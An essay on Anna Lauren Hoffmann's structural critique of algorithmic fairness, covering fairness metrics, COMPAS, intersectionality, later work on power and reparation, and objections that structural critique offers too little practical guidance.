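# Anna Lauren Hoffmann's structural critique of algorithmic fairness: its influence and its critics

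## What Hoffmann argued against algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the field of research that defines, measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how automated decisions treat people. It deals mostly with software that sorts people, such as by scoring loan applicants, ranking job candidates or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Much of the work is mathematical, and researchers in the United States have often taken their idea of injustice from American antidiscrimination law. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar, thinks they adopted it too uncritically. Her profile at the University of Washington Information School lists a 2014 doctorate in information studies and a 2017 article on how information researchers had applied the ideas of John Rawls, the American philosopher of distributive justice. Her best-known article reads more like political philosophy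 than computer science.

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argued that work on fair algorithms repeats three habits that legal and political theorists had long criticised in antidiscrimination law: looking for culprits, considering one kind of disadvantage at a time, and considering only a short list of goods. She calls this shared way of thinking "antidiscrimination discourse". It treats injustice as unfair treatment in the distribution of rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann is concerned with structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that institutions, norms and accumulated history produce, sometimes with no individual to blame. Arguments that fault fairness research for examining the algorithm but not the social order around it are called structural critiques.

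### What a fairness metric measures

A fairness metric is a statistical condition on a system's outputs. Take a bank that decides whether to lend. Let A stand for the applicant's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if the bank lends). Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

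Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a bank could satisfy this by lending to qualified people in one group and to unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. If repayment rates differ between the groups, the condition also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor. They proposed equalized odds instead:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

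With y = 1, the equation requires the bank to approve good borrowers from both groups at the same rate, which equalizes false negative rates (the share of good borrowers the bank turns down). With y = 0, it equalizes false positive rates. Hardt and his co-authors also defined a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which requires equality only for y = 1.

Hoffmann uses "equal opportunity" to mean parity in both false positive and false negative rates, which the 2016 paper calls equalized odds, but her argument does not depend on the label. Such loose usage was common at the time. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) used "equal opportunity" for parity in either error rate.

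Hardt and colleagues call both metrics "oblivious" because anyone can check them from the joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ, without knowing how the system works or where the data came from. This is convenient, since many scoring systems are proprietary. But the same paper proves that two situations with different underlying dependencies, which people might well judge differently, can generate identical statistics, so that no oblivious test can tell them apart. Hoffmann's complaint starts close to this limitation and goes much further.

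### From bad actors to bad data

Hoffmann's first criticism draws on a legal article, Freeman's (1978) *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law*, about the US Supreme Court's race cases from *Brown v. Board of Education* onwards. Freeman distinguished two ways of seeing discrimination. From the victim's perspective, it is a condition: no work, no money, poor housing, and the experience of always counting as a member of a group. From the perpetrator's perspective, it is an act, or a series of acts, that one person inflicts on another. Someone who takes the victim's perspective will think the problem unsolved until the conditions are gone, while on the perpetrator's perspective a court need only neutralise the wrongdoer's conduct.

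Freeman argued that American law had adopted the perpetrator's perspective through two ideas, "fault" and "causation". Fault confined liability to blameworthy individuals who had broken a norm that everyone else supposedly kept. It also created a large class of "innocents", who felt no responsibility for the conditions victims lived in and resented any burden of repairing them. Causation required victims to separate the conditions a particular wrongdoer had caused from everything else that held them back, even if winning the case would make no difference to their lives unless other conditions changed too.

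Hoffmann finds the same pattern in computing. Sometimes people get the blame, as when commentators trace a faulty product to the "blindspots" of a homogeneous engineering team. She grants that many researchers stress that discrimination can arise without intent, for instance when training data carry old prejudices into a new system. But she argues that they still look for a discrete source, blaming "bad data" or "bad algorithms" instead of bad people, and treat whatever they can't trace to such a source as someone else's problem or a fact of history. She is scathing about unconscious-bias training, in which staff treat prejudice as something that comes from outside them and, after a few all-day seminars, "count our demons exorcized".

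The analogy is looser than Hoffmann suggests. A judge who finds no culprit gives the plaintiff no remedy, but an engineer who traces an error to a skewed dataset has not ruled out other causes or prevented anyone from acting on them. Hoffmann bases her claim that fairness researchers set those other causes aside on a reading of selected papers, reports and press articles. Her account of what the metrics themselves cover is hard to dispute, though, because an equation in A, Y and Ŷ has no term for why the groups differ.

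### One axis at a time

Hoffmann's next criticism builds on *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), in which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw examined how courts handled discrimination suits by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five women challenged a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had employed women (white ones) throughout. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company, and refused to let them combine the two grounds into what it called a "super-remedy".

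The plaintiff in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* had the reverse problem. The court held that a woman who complained of discrimination as a Black woman could not represent women in general, so she could not use the company's overall figures on men and women. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, who were too few for the statistics to prove discrimination.

Crenshaw called what these courts missed intersectionality. Hoffmann relies on Crenshaw's image of a basement, which comes from the same article as her better-known image of traffic at a crossroads. In the basement, disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most burdened at the bottom. People in the room above open a hatch for anyone who can say that they would already be upstairs but for a single factor. Only those at the top of the stack can climb through. Hoffmann therefore reads intersectionality as an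 account of how institutions produce and rank categories of people. On this reading, adding up a person's disadvantages does not amount to an intersectional analysis.

Hoffmann tests two computing papers against this standard. Kearns and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass a fairness test on race and on gender while failing badly on the combination. In a population divided evenly by race and by gender, for example, a system that approves only Black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women. They proposed checking fairness across an exponentially large number of subgroups. They proved that this is computationally hard in the worst case, then showed that ordinary machine-learning shortcuts made it workable on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

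Hoffmann calls the subgroup method of Kearns and his co-authors an improvement that still falls short, because intersectionality is "not a matter of randomly combining infinite variables" to find disadvantages. This is unfair to the method, since they insist on structured families of subgroups because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong. But her underlying objection still holds. Race and gender enter their model as given columns of data, and no step in the procedure examines how people came to be sorted that way.

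Hoffmann is less critical of the other paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Hoffmann credits the study with beginning to show that differences between groups can arise from the way labels interact inside a system. She objects to its scope, because its stated aim of "increasing phenotypic and demographic representation in face datasets and algorithmic evaluation" leaves aside the institutions that use the technology. Buolamwini and Gebru had acknowledged this gap themselves, writing that accountability should include consent and redress, which the study did not focus on. Hoffmann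 notes that both had stressed the institutional problem elsewhere.

Hoffmann also worries about research that studies only disadvantage. Crenshaw had observed that race and sex become visible in law when they hurt someone, while the benefits of being white or male go unnoticed. Hoffmann sees the same pattern in a founding article of the field, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). The article opens with airline reservation software that systematically favoured one carrier, but from then on it discusses systematic disadvantage. Hoffmann argues that researchers who ask only which group does worse never ask what makes the other group's position the normal one.

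Equalized odds treats groups symmetrically, but Hoffmann argues that equal errors can still have unequal consequences, because a better-off person is more likely to have the time and money to contest a wrong decision. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud detector wrongly flags 50 of the 500 honest claimants in each of two groups. The false positive rate is 10% for both, so the detector is fair by that measure. Everyone it flags can appeal, but 80% of those flagged in the first group get the error reversed, compared with 40% in the second. That leaves 10 people harmed in the first group and 30 in the second.

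An analyst could detect this particular gap by recomputing the rates after appeals (2% against 6%), if the agency keeps the records. The example is therefore a stronger argument against measuring only the algorithm's output than against measurement itself. But the recomputed rates would not explain why one group can afford to appeal and the other cannot, which is the question Hoffmann wants people to focus on.

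### Rights, opportunities, resources and what they leave out

Hoffmann points out that the topics fairness researchers write about, such as hiring, credit, sentencing, school admissions, consumer protection and online speech, all fit the liberal rubric of rights, opportunities and material resources. Against this rubric she cites the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously* (2006) took up Rawls's idea that the subject of justice is the basic structure of society. Hoffmann draws on Young to argue that a theory about who gets which goods cannot account for the design of institutions, which determines who holds decision-making power and which kinds of people count as normal. The example is a building without wheelchair access. Two people may have the same right to enter it and the same money to spend inside, but the architect has built in a standard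 of mobility that keeps one of them out.

Some harms don't involve losing a good such as a job or a loan. Safiya Noble, a scholar of information, once searched Google for "black girls" while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and nieces, and the first result was a pornographic site, as Cardiff University's *The Internet Never Forgets* recounts. Hoffmann argues that lost money can be replaced and violated rights restored, but that an apology, a software tweak or even compensation is a poor remedy for an attack on someone's dignity. She also objects to picturing an algorithm as a separate object whose effects can be measured, like the ripples from a rock in a stream. Search engines and platforms help form what race or gender means to their users, and so they shape the background against which people judge whether a distribution is fair.

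Hoffmann also argues, more bluntly, that the focus on distribution "has not worked" for the people in Crenshaw's basement, and she cites mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps. This evidence supports her less than she suggests, because a wealth gap is itself a fact about distribution. It shows that the law failed to deliver resources, which may still have been the right aim. Noble's case supports her position better, because it is hard to say what one would redistribute there.

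### From fairness to inclusion

In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) extended her suspicion of fairness to technology companies' promises of inclusion through more diverse datasets, more diverse teams and more options on sign-up forms. Her central term, "data violence", covers the material, symbolic and other violence that data technologies and their suppliers inflict. She adapted it from the legal scholar Dean Spade, who uses "administrative violence" for state systems that sort people by race, gender or origin, and she extended it to private firms. Her examples range from the special censuses that preceded the forced removal of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee to airport body scanners that mark transgender travellers as anomalies. The term covers a very wide range of harms and does not by itself indicate how severe each one is.

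"Discursive violence" is a narrower term for the talk and habits of thought that make other violence seem normal, or at least not wrong. Hoffmann takes the model from Cynthia Enloe, who studies how societies come to depend on military values and stop noticing them. Hoffmann argues that the language of inclusion similarly scatters opposition and deepens people's dependence on the systems that hurt them.

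Hoffmann illustrates her argument with Tinder. After reports that other users were harassing transgender people on the dating app, the company added more gender options and filters and advertised the change under the slogan #AllTypesAllSwipes. Hoffmann concedes that the new controls can reduce harm to individuals. But she argues that they also make users responsible for managing their own safety, and that a transgender user gains recognition only by becoming a "type" that the software can process. The company gets good publicity and more detailed, commercially valuable data.

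Facial recognition followed a similar course. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft announced better accuracy across skin tones, and IBM released what was then the largest available set of face images balanced by skin tone, gender and age. Hoffmann also cites a case in which low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to diversify a face dataset. These measures address the finding about error rates but leave out the option of not building the system, and she remarks on the "near total absence of the word 'no'" in data ethics. But before she had finished revising, IBM said it intended to give up facial recognition work, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police. She recorded this in a note and added that the long-term meaning was unclear.

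### What she proposes, and what she does not claim

Hoffmann closes the 2019 article with three directions for research. The first is to study the institutions and social orders that algorithmic systems put into practice, along with the failures of those systems. The second is to examine how advantage arises and comes to look normal, as well as who is worse off. The third is to drop the assumption that data and algorithms merely inform decisions about who gets what, and to confront how they help set the terms on which people make such decisions. Researchers have since used these directions to argue for attention to power and justice, while critics of structural critique in general complain that it gives practitioners too little to act on.

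Hoffmann is more combative in the later article, where she endorses refusal, abolition, contestation and outright prohibition as responses that confront power openly. She names the four in a single sentence and leaves the detail to the writers she cites. One of her sources on refusal is the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019), which she wrote with nine other scholars.

The claims in both articles are more limited than their titles suggest. Hoffmann says that *Where fairness fails* deals only with US discussions of fairness and discrimination, so it does not show that European equality law, for example, has the same defects. She writes that there are "(perhaps fatal) limits" to what antidiscrimination discourse can do for social justice, but says she is offering no "fatal diagnosis" of research on data and discrimination, whose limits she considers neither absolute nor impossible to overcome.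 She accepts that attention to rights, opportunities and resources can help oppressed people and may belong in future solutions, and denies only that it has been enough on its own. She describes the survey of inclusion campaigns in *Terms of inclusion* as selective and meant to provoke.

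## How researchers used the critique to argue for power and justice

People who want to move from fairness metrics to questions of power often start by pointing out that the metrics contradict one another. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) uses the standard example of COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. They found that, among defendants not arrested in the next two years, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Their figures were correct, but so was the reply from Northpointe, the company behind the program, that a high-risk label meant a similar chance of reoffending in either group. Northpointe argued that this was the proper test.

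A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a program flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested, and 80% of the people it flags are rearrested. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 40 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 20% in the first group (100 of the 500 people who were not rearrested) and 5% in the second (40 of 800). The program performs equally well in both groups by two reasonable measures, and the gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in arrest rates. Computer scientists have proved that no program can satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's unless the groups' arrest rates match or the predictions are perfect.

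An engineer can respond by choosing which standard to break. Structural critics ask instead why police arrest one group two and a half times as often, and whether the figure reflects offending or policing. Problems with police data can be visible without comparing error rates by race. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) cite Rashida Richardson and others, who surveyed thirteen US jurisdictions with predictive policing software. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

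### Race as more than a column of data

Hanna and her co-authors, all at Google, presented their paper in January 2020 at the field's main conference, now known as FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They argue that race is "a structural, institutional, and relational phenomenon", but that fairness researchers treat it as a fixed attribute of a person. In their account, censuses, courts, employers and police forces made racial categories and keep remaking them, usually while distributing something of value.

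Hanna and colleagues' most telling example is the COMPAS data. Broward County's race labels match those of the US census, except that the county counted "Hispanic" as a race and had no category for Pacific Islanders. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people, so ProPublica had computed the best-known ratio in the field without knowing who decided which defendants were Black, or how. Police records elsewhere may rely on what the person says, on other state records or on an officer's impression, and the same person's recorded race can change from one record to the next.

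"Race" can refer to several things a researcher could measure. Hanna and colleagues take a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth that includes the identity people give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race others see in them, the race they think others see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for a single person, and they suit different purposes. Someone studying racial profiling needs to know what race a police officer saw, while the box on the form is better for tracking population change. A researcher who picks the wrong measure may understate a disparity.

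Hanna and colleagues also cite findings by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner that people may report a different race after losing a job or going to prison. This complicates metrics such as equalized odds, which require a person's group to be settled before the decision. If imprisonment changes how people later describe their race, a court's decision can alter the variable an auditor would use to check the court.

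Hanna and colleagues still want to keep racial categories. They reject Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes's proposal to use machine learning to infer "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation, because race still has power over people's lives and the public would read the new groups as races anyway. They advise researchers to justify the categories they use, collect several measures of race where possible, and follow health researchers who have moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. Much of this advice calls for better measurement, so they are less hostile to quantitative work than their theoretical language suggests. But they end with a political point from the writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who thinks that the inaccuracy of a classification matters less than "who has the power to classify".

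### From fairness to power and repair

In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri raised the same concern in a one-page *Nature* article titled "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". For example, a bank might replace its loan officers with a vendor's scoring system that satisfies equalized odds. Approvals may be no less fair than before, but an applicant who could once argue with someone at the branch would now face a company that has no duty to answer her, and the bank itself may be unable to change the system. Comparing error rates would not reveal this shift in power, which is what Kalluri wanted people to ask about.

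The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similar position through feminist political philosophy in "Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice" (2022). *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness fixes for early warning systems under vendors' control, summarizes her as arguing that even a fair distribution may matter little socially if the underlying power relations don't change. This goes further than saying that metrics are incomplete, because it implies that a team could fully meet its fairness target and still make little social difference.

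The history of educational testing is useful for judging that claim, because testing experts have been checking exams for group differences for at least six decades. Older standardised tests assumed knowledge of polo, regattas and ballet. To address this, the experts compared how groups performed on each exam question and kept the ones that met a statistical criterion. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that this work pushed aside more basic questions, such as how the testers had defined ability, whether anyone should predict it, and whom an exam might harm even when it worked as intended.

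Madaio and colleagues see the same habit in research on educational software. They criticise the assumption, which they find explicit in a review by René Kizilcec and Hansol Lee, that "the innovation is beneficial in general", so that researchers need only make sure everyone gets a fair share of the benefit. Suppose a program predicts equally well for boys and girls which students will drop out. A school could use the predictions to assign tutors, or to steer weak students elsewhere to protect its results. The predictions would be equally accurate in either case. Madaio and colleagues therefore want educators to consider dismantling some systems as well as redesigning them. The old exam questions show that the narrower method can still do some good, since removing the regatta question helped students who had never seen a regatta.

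In *The Injustice of Fairness*, the sociologist Jenny Davis and the digital culture scholar Apryl Williams go furthest, arguing that "algorithmic reparation", which centres on repair and redress, should replace fairness as the foundation of algorithmic ethics. They had introduced the idea in a 2021 article with Michael Yang. Fairness metrics compare how applicants are treated given their current circumstances. A lender guided by reparation would also ask why some applicants have thin credit histories. If earlier lenders had shut their families out, it would regard that exclusion as a debt that approving equally creditworthy people at equal rates would not repay.

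Green observes that proposals for algorithmic justice, including the 2021 article on reparation, involve giving up the standard Northpointe appealed to, under which a score means the same thing for every group. He adds that American antidiscrimination law would generally bar this. If he is right, the law that Hoffmann faulted for leaving hierarchy in place also obstructs one of the main proposals for dismantling it. That would support her diagnosis, but it would also make reparation hard to put into practice soon.

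### What people cite Hoffmann for

*Where fairness fails* has become a standard reference, though researchers cite it for quite different purposes. Hoffmann's profile at the University of Washington Information School lists a reprint in a 2022 textbook, *Ethics of Data and Analytics*, and the Social Science Research Council includes the article in the citation library of its Just Tech programme. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024), a paper on the power structures around algorithms, also cites it.

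Green uses Hoffmann's critique to sum up what is wrong with the field. In a single sentence he lists the three habits she criticised, beginning with the search for bad actors, and quotes her on "mirroring some of antidiscrimination discourse's most problematic tendencies". His summary is accurate, but it leaves out her point that many computing researchers had already moved from looking for bad actors to looking for bad data and bad algorithms.

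Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, cite Hoffmann for something she argued against. They list her article, along with those of Crenshaw and Kearns, among works that introduced "intersectional fairness considerations", which they describe as accounting for several sensitive attributes (such as race and sex) through "their structural combinations". Hoffmann had written that combining attributes is not what intersectionality means. The mistake matters because her critique would have supported their argument. They go on to say that such combinations miss the influence of people's surroundings, and they cite Kasirzadeh, one of their co-authors, on the need to study structural injustice.

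Software engineers have used the article differently. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, cite it for the observation that AI practitioners often fail to consider what designing fair technology would mean. They cite it again, alongside Hoffmann's earlier paper with Daniel Greene and Luke Stark, for the claim that the usual conceptions of fairness do not produce systems free from discrimination, even within their technical scope. Hoffmann's article is the wrong kind of support for this second claim, which is empirical, because she analysed concepts and other people's texts and did not test any system.

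A citation count would combine all of these, so it would be a poor measure of how many researchers accept her argument or have followed it closely.

### One circle of critics

Hanna and colleagues say they "build on" earlier criticism of fairness frameworks, and they cite Hoffmann for it once, next to "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" by Andrew Selbst and co-authors. They also thank her for comments on their draft. Hoffmann had thanked Alex Hanna and Sorelle Friedler, one of Selbst's co-authors, in her own paper, and wrote that it would not have been possible without conversations at a 2017 workshop on intersectionality and algorithmic discrimination.

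The dates also make it hard to credit Hoffmann with starting the turn to power. Her journal received the article in September 2018 and published it online in May 2019. Selbst's paper appeared in the proceedings of the field's 2019 conference. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's book on automated decisions about the poor had both come out in 2018, and Hoffmann draws on both authors. She quotes Eubanks's warning that automated tools will intensify structural inequalities unless they are built to dismantle those inequalities. Hanna and colleagues took the idea that race operates as a kind of technology from Ruha Benjamin's 2019 book *Race After Technology*. Kasirzadeh and Hoffmann both drew on Iris Marion Young, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently.

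Madaio and colleagues refer readers to Hanna's paper for a critique of the field's quantitative methods. Arguments that Hoffmann helped form may well reach people this way, through writers she advised and without her name attached. One could equally say that she passed on what she had learned from Noble, Eubanks and the workshop.

The most original part of Hoffmann's argument is her detailed comparison with antidiscrimination law, so this is probably the best place to look for her influence. Valença and de Souza Santos reviewed 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences and found ten that accused fairness practice of reproducing the hierarchies it claims to fight. In describing these ten, they write of "mirroring liberal anti-discrimination approaches that individualize injustice", which sounds much like Hoffmann. But they had read her work, so the resemblance may come from their wording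 rather than from the ten papers.

### How far engineers have followed

The same review gives some idea of how far the argument has spread beyond the field where it began. To cover engineering, Valença and de Souza Santos collected 45 literature reviews on software fairness published from 2017 to 2025. All 45 defined fairness as an absence of bias or discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also described it as a formal property of the system. Thirty-nine included altering the model or algorithm as a remedy. Only seven covered intersectional metrics.

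Of the 25 papers from the other disciplines, 23 treat fairness as a social and political matter shaped by power and history. Eleven recommend involving the people whom a technology affects, and seven defend refusing to build some technologies at all, a remedy that the engineering reviews did not list.

Valença and de Souza Santos found a real contrast, but their method exaggerates it. They selected humanities papers using criteria that included criticism of engineers' approaches, so they were bound to find plenty of it. On the engineering side, they read only reviews, which repeat older work and lag behind new research. Their figures also describe software engineering rather than FAccT, where Hanna's paper appeared in the same year as one by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues on reorienting the study of fairness "around issues of power".

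Sorting papers into technical and social ones is a matter of judgement. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), an earlier literature review, classifies an article titled "Feminist AI: Can We Expect Our AI Systems to Become Feminist?" as technical.

Valença and de Souza Santos illustrate what engineers miss with a case from Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers died after navigation software sent them through areas under militia control. They argue that no metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence and geography. The harm is shocking, though the case is a slightly unfair test of fairness metrics, since nobody designed equalized odds for planning routes. Marking dangerous streets on the map might have saved those drivers, but it might also have left the people who live there without taxis. Choosing between these outcomes is a question of justice, which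 the software company would be deciding for the city.

Some engineers have accepted the criticism and continued to measure fairness. Several of the 45 reviews concede that statistical methods do not address the root causes of discrimination, but they list this as one limitation among many, alongside missing data and computational demands. *Fairness Theatre* repeats Kasirzadeh's argument and quotes Hanna's phrase about race in a section on the limits of statistical fairness. It then says that it does not claim fairness metrics reveal structural injustice, and proceeds with its evaluation. Acknowledging the problem is more honest than ignoring it, but this approach is close to what Hoffmann complained of in 2019, when she wrote that researchers admit structural concerns and then place them beyond the scope of analysis.

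### Hoffmann after 2020

Hoffmann's later work has moved away from fairness metrics. In 2021 she published "The unremarked optimum" with N. L. Stevens and S. Florini, on whiteness, optimization and control in the history of databases. It examines how advantage comes to look normal, one of the research directions she had proposed two years earlier. That same year she examined her own side of the debate in a *Global Perspectives* essay, "Even when you are a solution you are a problem", subtitled "an uncomfortable reflection on feminist data ethics".

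In 2025 Hoffmann and Marika Cifor, one of her co-authors on the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, published a four-page essay, "What Do We Learn About AI If We Ask a Lesbian Feminist?", in the women's and gender studies journal *Signs*. The Information School profile also lists a conference talk from that year on the manifesto's "reverberations".

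## The objection that structural critique gives too little guidance

A county that uses a program such as COMPAS to assess defendants has to decide what to do with it, usually before the contract comes up for renewal. It can keep the program, adjust it until the false positive rates match, or drop it and leave the decision to judges. It can also spend the money on reminders and bus fares. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) note in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that many people miss court dates because they lack transport or are confused about the time and place.

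A common complaint is that structural critique does not help people who build or audit systems. Those who make this complaint argue that these people must choose now from the options they have, so a critique is useful to them only if it shows which options are better. On this view, structural critics mostly reply that none of the options is enough, which leaves the choice unguided. The complaint is usually about structural critique in general and not about Hoffmann by name, so how well it fits her own articles is a separate question.

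### Does a critique have to rank the options?

The deadlines are real, but they don't determine which options to consider. An engineer tuning the county's program can use equalized odds to rank keeping it against adjusting it, but not to rank either against bus fares, because the metric applies only to decisions that sort people. Structural critics add options to the list. The objection still has some force, because a longer list can make the choice harder if nobody explains how to compare the options.

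The demand for a ranking is too strict, though, because showing that one option is worthless is already a kind of guidance. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement once wanted software to predict which visa applicants would contribute positively to society. Abebe and colleagues recount that a group of computing scholars told the agency that no computational method could reliably measure this, and that the agency later abandoned the plan. The scholars' case did not depend on having a better way to vet applicants.

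The remaining premise, that structural critics find every option insufficient, fits Hoffmann fairly well. In *Where fairness fails* she warns that neither better code nor better training data offers an easy "fix" for the problems she describes. If the problem lies in how institutions rank people, a critic who offered a software patch would be misdescribing it. But some partial measures can be better than others, and Hoffmann offers no way to tell which. Her proposals for future work are for researchers, and a county official who accepted all of them would still not know whether to renew the contract. This is a gap in the article, but not a reason to think her diagnosis is wrong.

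### "A bandage for a bandage"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who accepts much of the structural diagnosis, makes one of the more developed versions of this objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026). He looks back on algorithmic fairness, a field he left after writing the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. He calls the textbook a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

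His main example is software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews or simple games, such as one that measures how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested a video product called Retorio found that a candidate scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a product would not be worth using even if men and women received equal average scores.

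Narayanan suspects that employers buy these tools partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose staff. On this view the software is a bandage over a broken hiring process, and the bias audit is "a bandage for a bandage". He adds that employers mostly use the tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so poorer people bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. Fairness metrics don't capture this because they usually measure one system at a time.

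Narayanan also finds surprisingly few cases in which treating an algorithmic harm as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. His examples include Amazon, which scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and a British police force, which altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. In other cases, the main problem was often something other than discrimination. In the Dutch welfare scandal that brought down the government in 2021, officials used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, and he sees the main problem as the lack of any real chance to appeal.

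In other cases people disagree about what fairness requires. A 2016 investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan asks how much of the country's history one retailer has to repair, and thinks the public should decide this through democratic politics, rather than scholars using a formula.

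Hoffmann might agree with much of this. Narayanan does not discuss *Where fairness fails*, but he cites her paper with Daniel Greene and Luke Stark among works on how companies co-opted the fairness movement. He criticizes what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale called the "second wave" of algorithmic accountability, which took a more structural approach. He thinks this research engaged less with the technical details of the systems, which limited it to "somewhat blunt (albeit vitally important) questions" such as which systems anyone should build at all. He gives no examples of this bluntness, and not all structural work has it. Hanna and colleagues' advice on which measure of race suits which study is both structural and quite technical.

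### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisations that set the goals, turn them into rules or software, and apply the results to people. Megan Stevenson's study of pretrial risk scores in Kentucky shows why this might help. After judges began using the scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. This finding gives the state a specific problem to work on. Nobody would have found it by auditing the scores, and a general account of structural racism would not have led anyone to compare counties.

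Narayanan also wants more comparison of costs. Suppose a welfare agency has $500,000 for grants of $1,000. If it spends $100,000 on a model that identifies the neediest applicants, it can make 400 grants. If 75% of those go to the people the agency most wants to help, it reaches 300 of them. With a free, cruder eligibility rule that is right 65% of the time, the agency could make 500 grants and reach 325, so the less accurate method helps more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this can happen under certain conditions.

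This sort of arithmetic can support radical conclusions. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they inferred that even a short detention does grave harm, and they concluded that no existing risk tool can pick out people dangerous enough to justify it. People may be poor judges of how bad jail would be. But the county with the expiring contract could act on this result, which would favour detaining fewer people over adjusting the program.

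Much of Narayanan's chapter is still a research agenda. For instance, he imagines software that could explain its decisions and handle some appeals, but says it was not close to being achieved in 2025. An official would get more practical help from him than from Hoffmann, provided somebody had already done the study.

### Metrics as warning signs

Narayanan himself accepts a more modest defence of fairness metrics. He, Barocas and Hardt hold that metrics are "at best diagnostics" that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Abebe and colleagues take a similar view. Metrics can be useful in this role even though they don't fix the discrimination they help detect.

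Warning signs tend to become targets. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another is strong evidence of unlawful disparity. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 70%, which should prompt an investigation. If it raises the women's rate to 40%, the ratio reaches 80% and the warning disappears, even if no one has found out what was wrong. Abebe and colleagues report that some practitioners enforce the ratio strictly while neglecting other aspects of discrimination.

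In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that fairness metrics themselves give too little guidance. They borrow a distinction from political philosophy between ideal theorists, who describe a just world and measure how far the real one falls short, and non-ideal theorists, who start from an actual complaint and look for its causes. They regard fairness metrics as ideal theory on a small scale. A metric can reveal a gap between groups, but not what caused it or who has a duty to close it. For example, the gap between white and East Asian students in American universities and the gap between white and Black students both violate demographic parity, though they have very different histories.

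They describe an experiment in which Lipton and others applied an algorithm to real admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to satisfy demographic parity between men and women without using gender directly. It used applicants' subfields instead, favouring those that more women had historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, and penalising male-dominated ones such as machine learning. It achieved parity overall but disadvantaged women in the fields that had the fewest of them.

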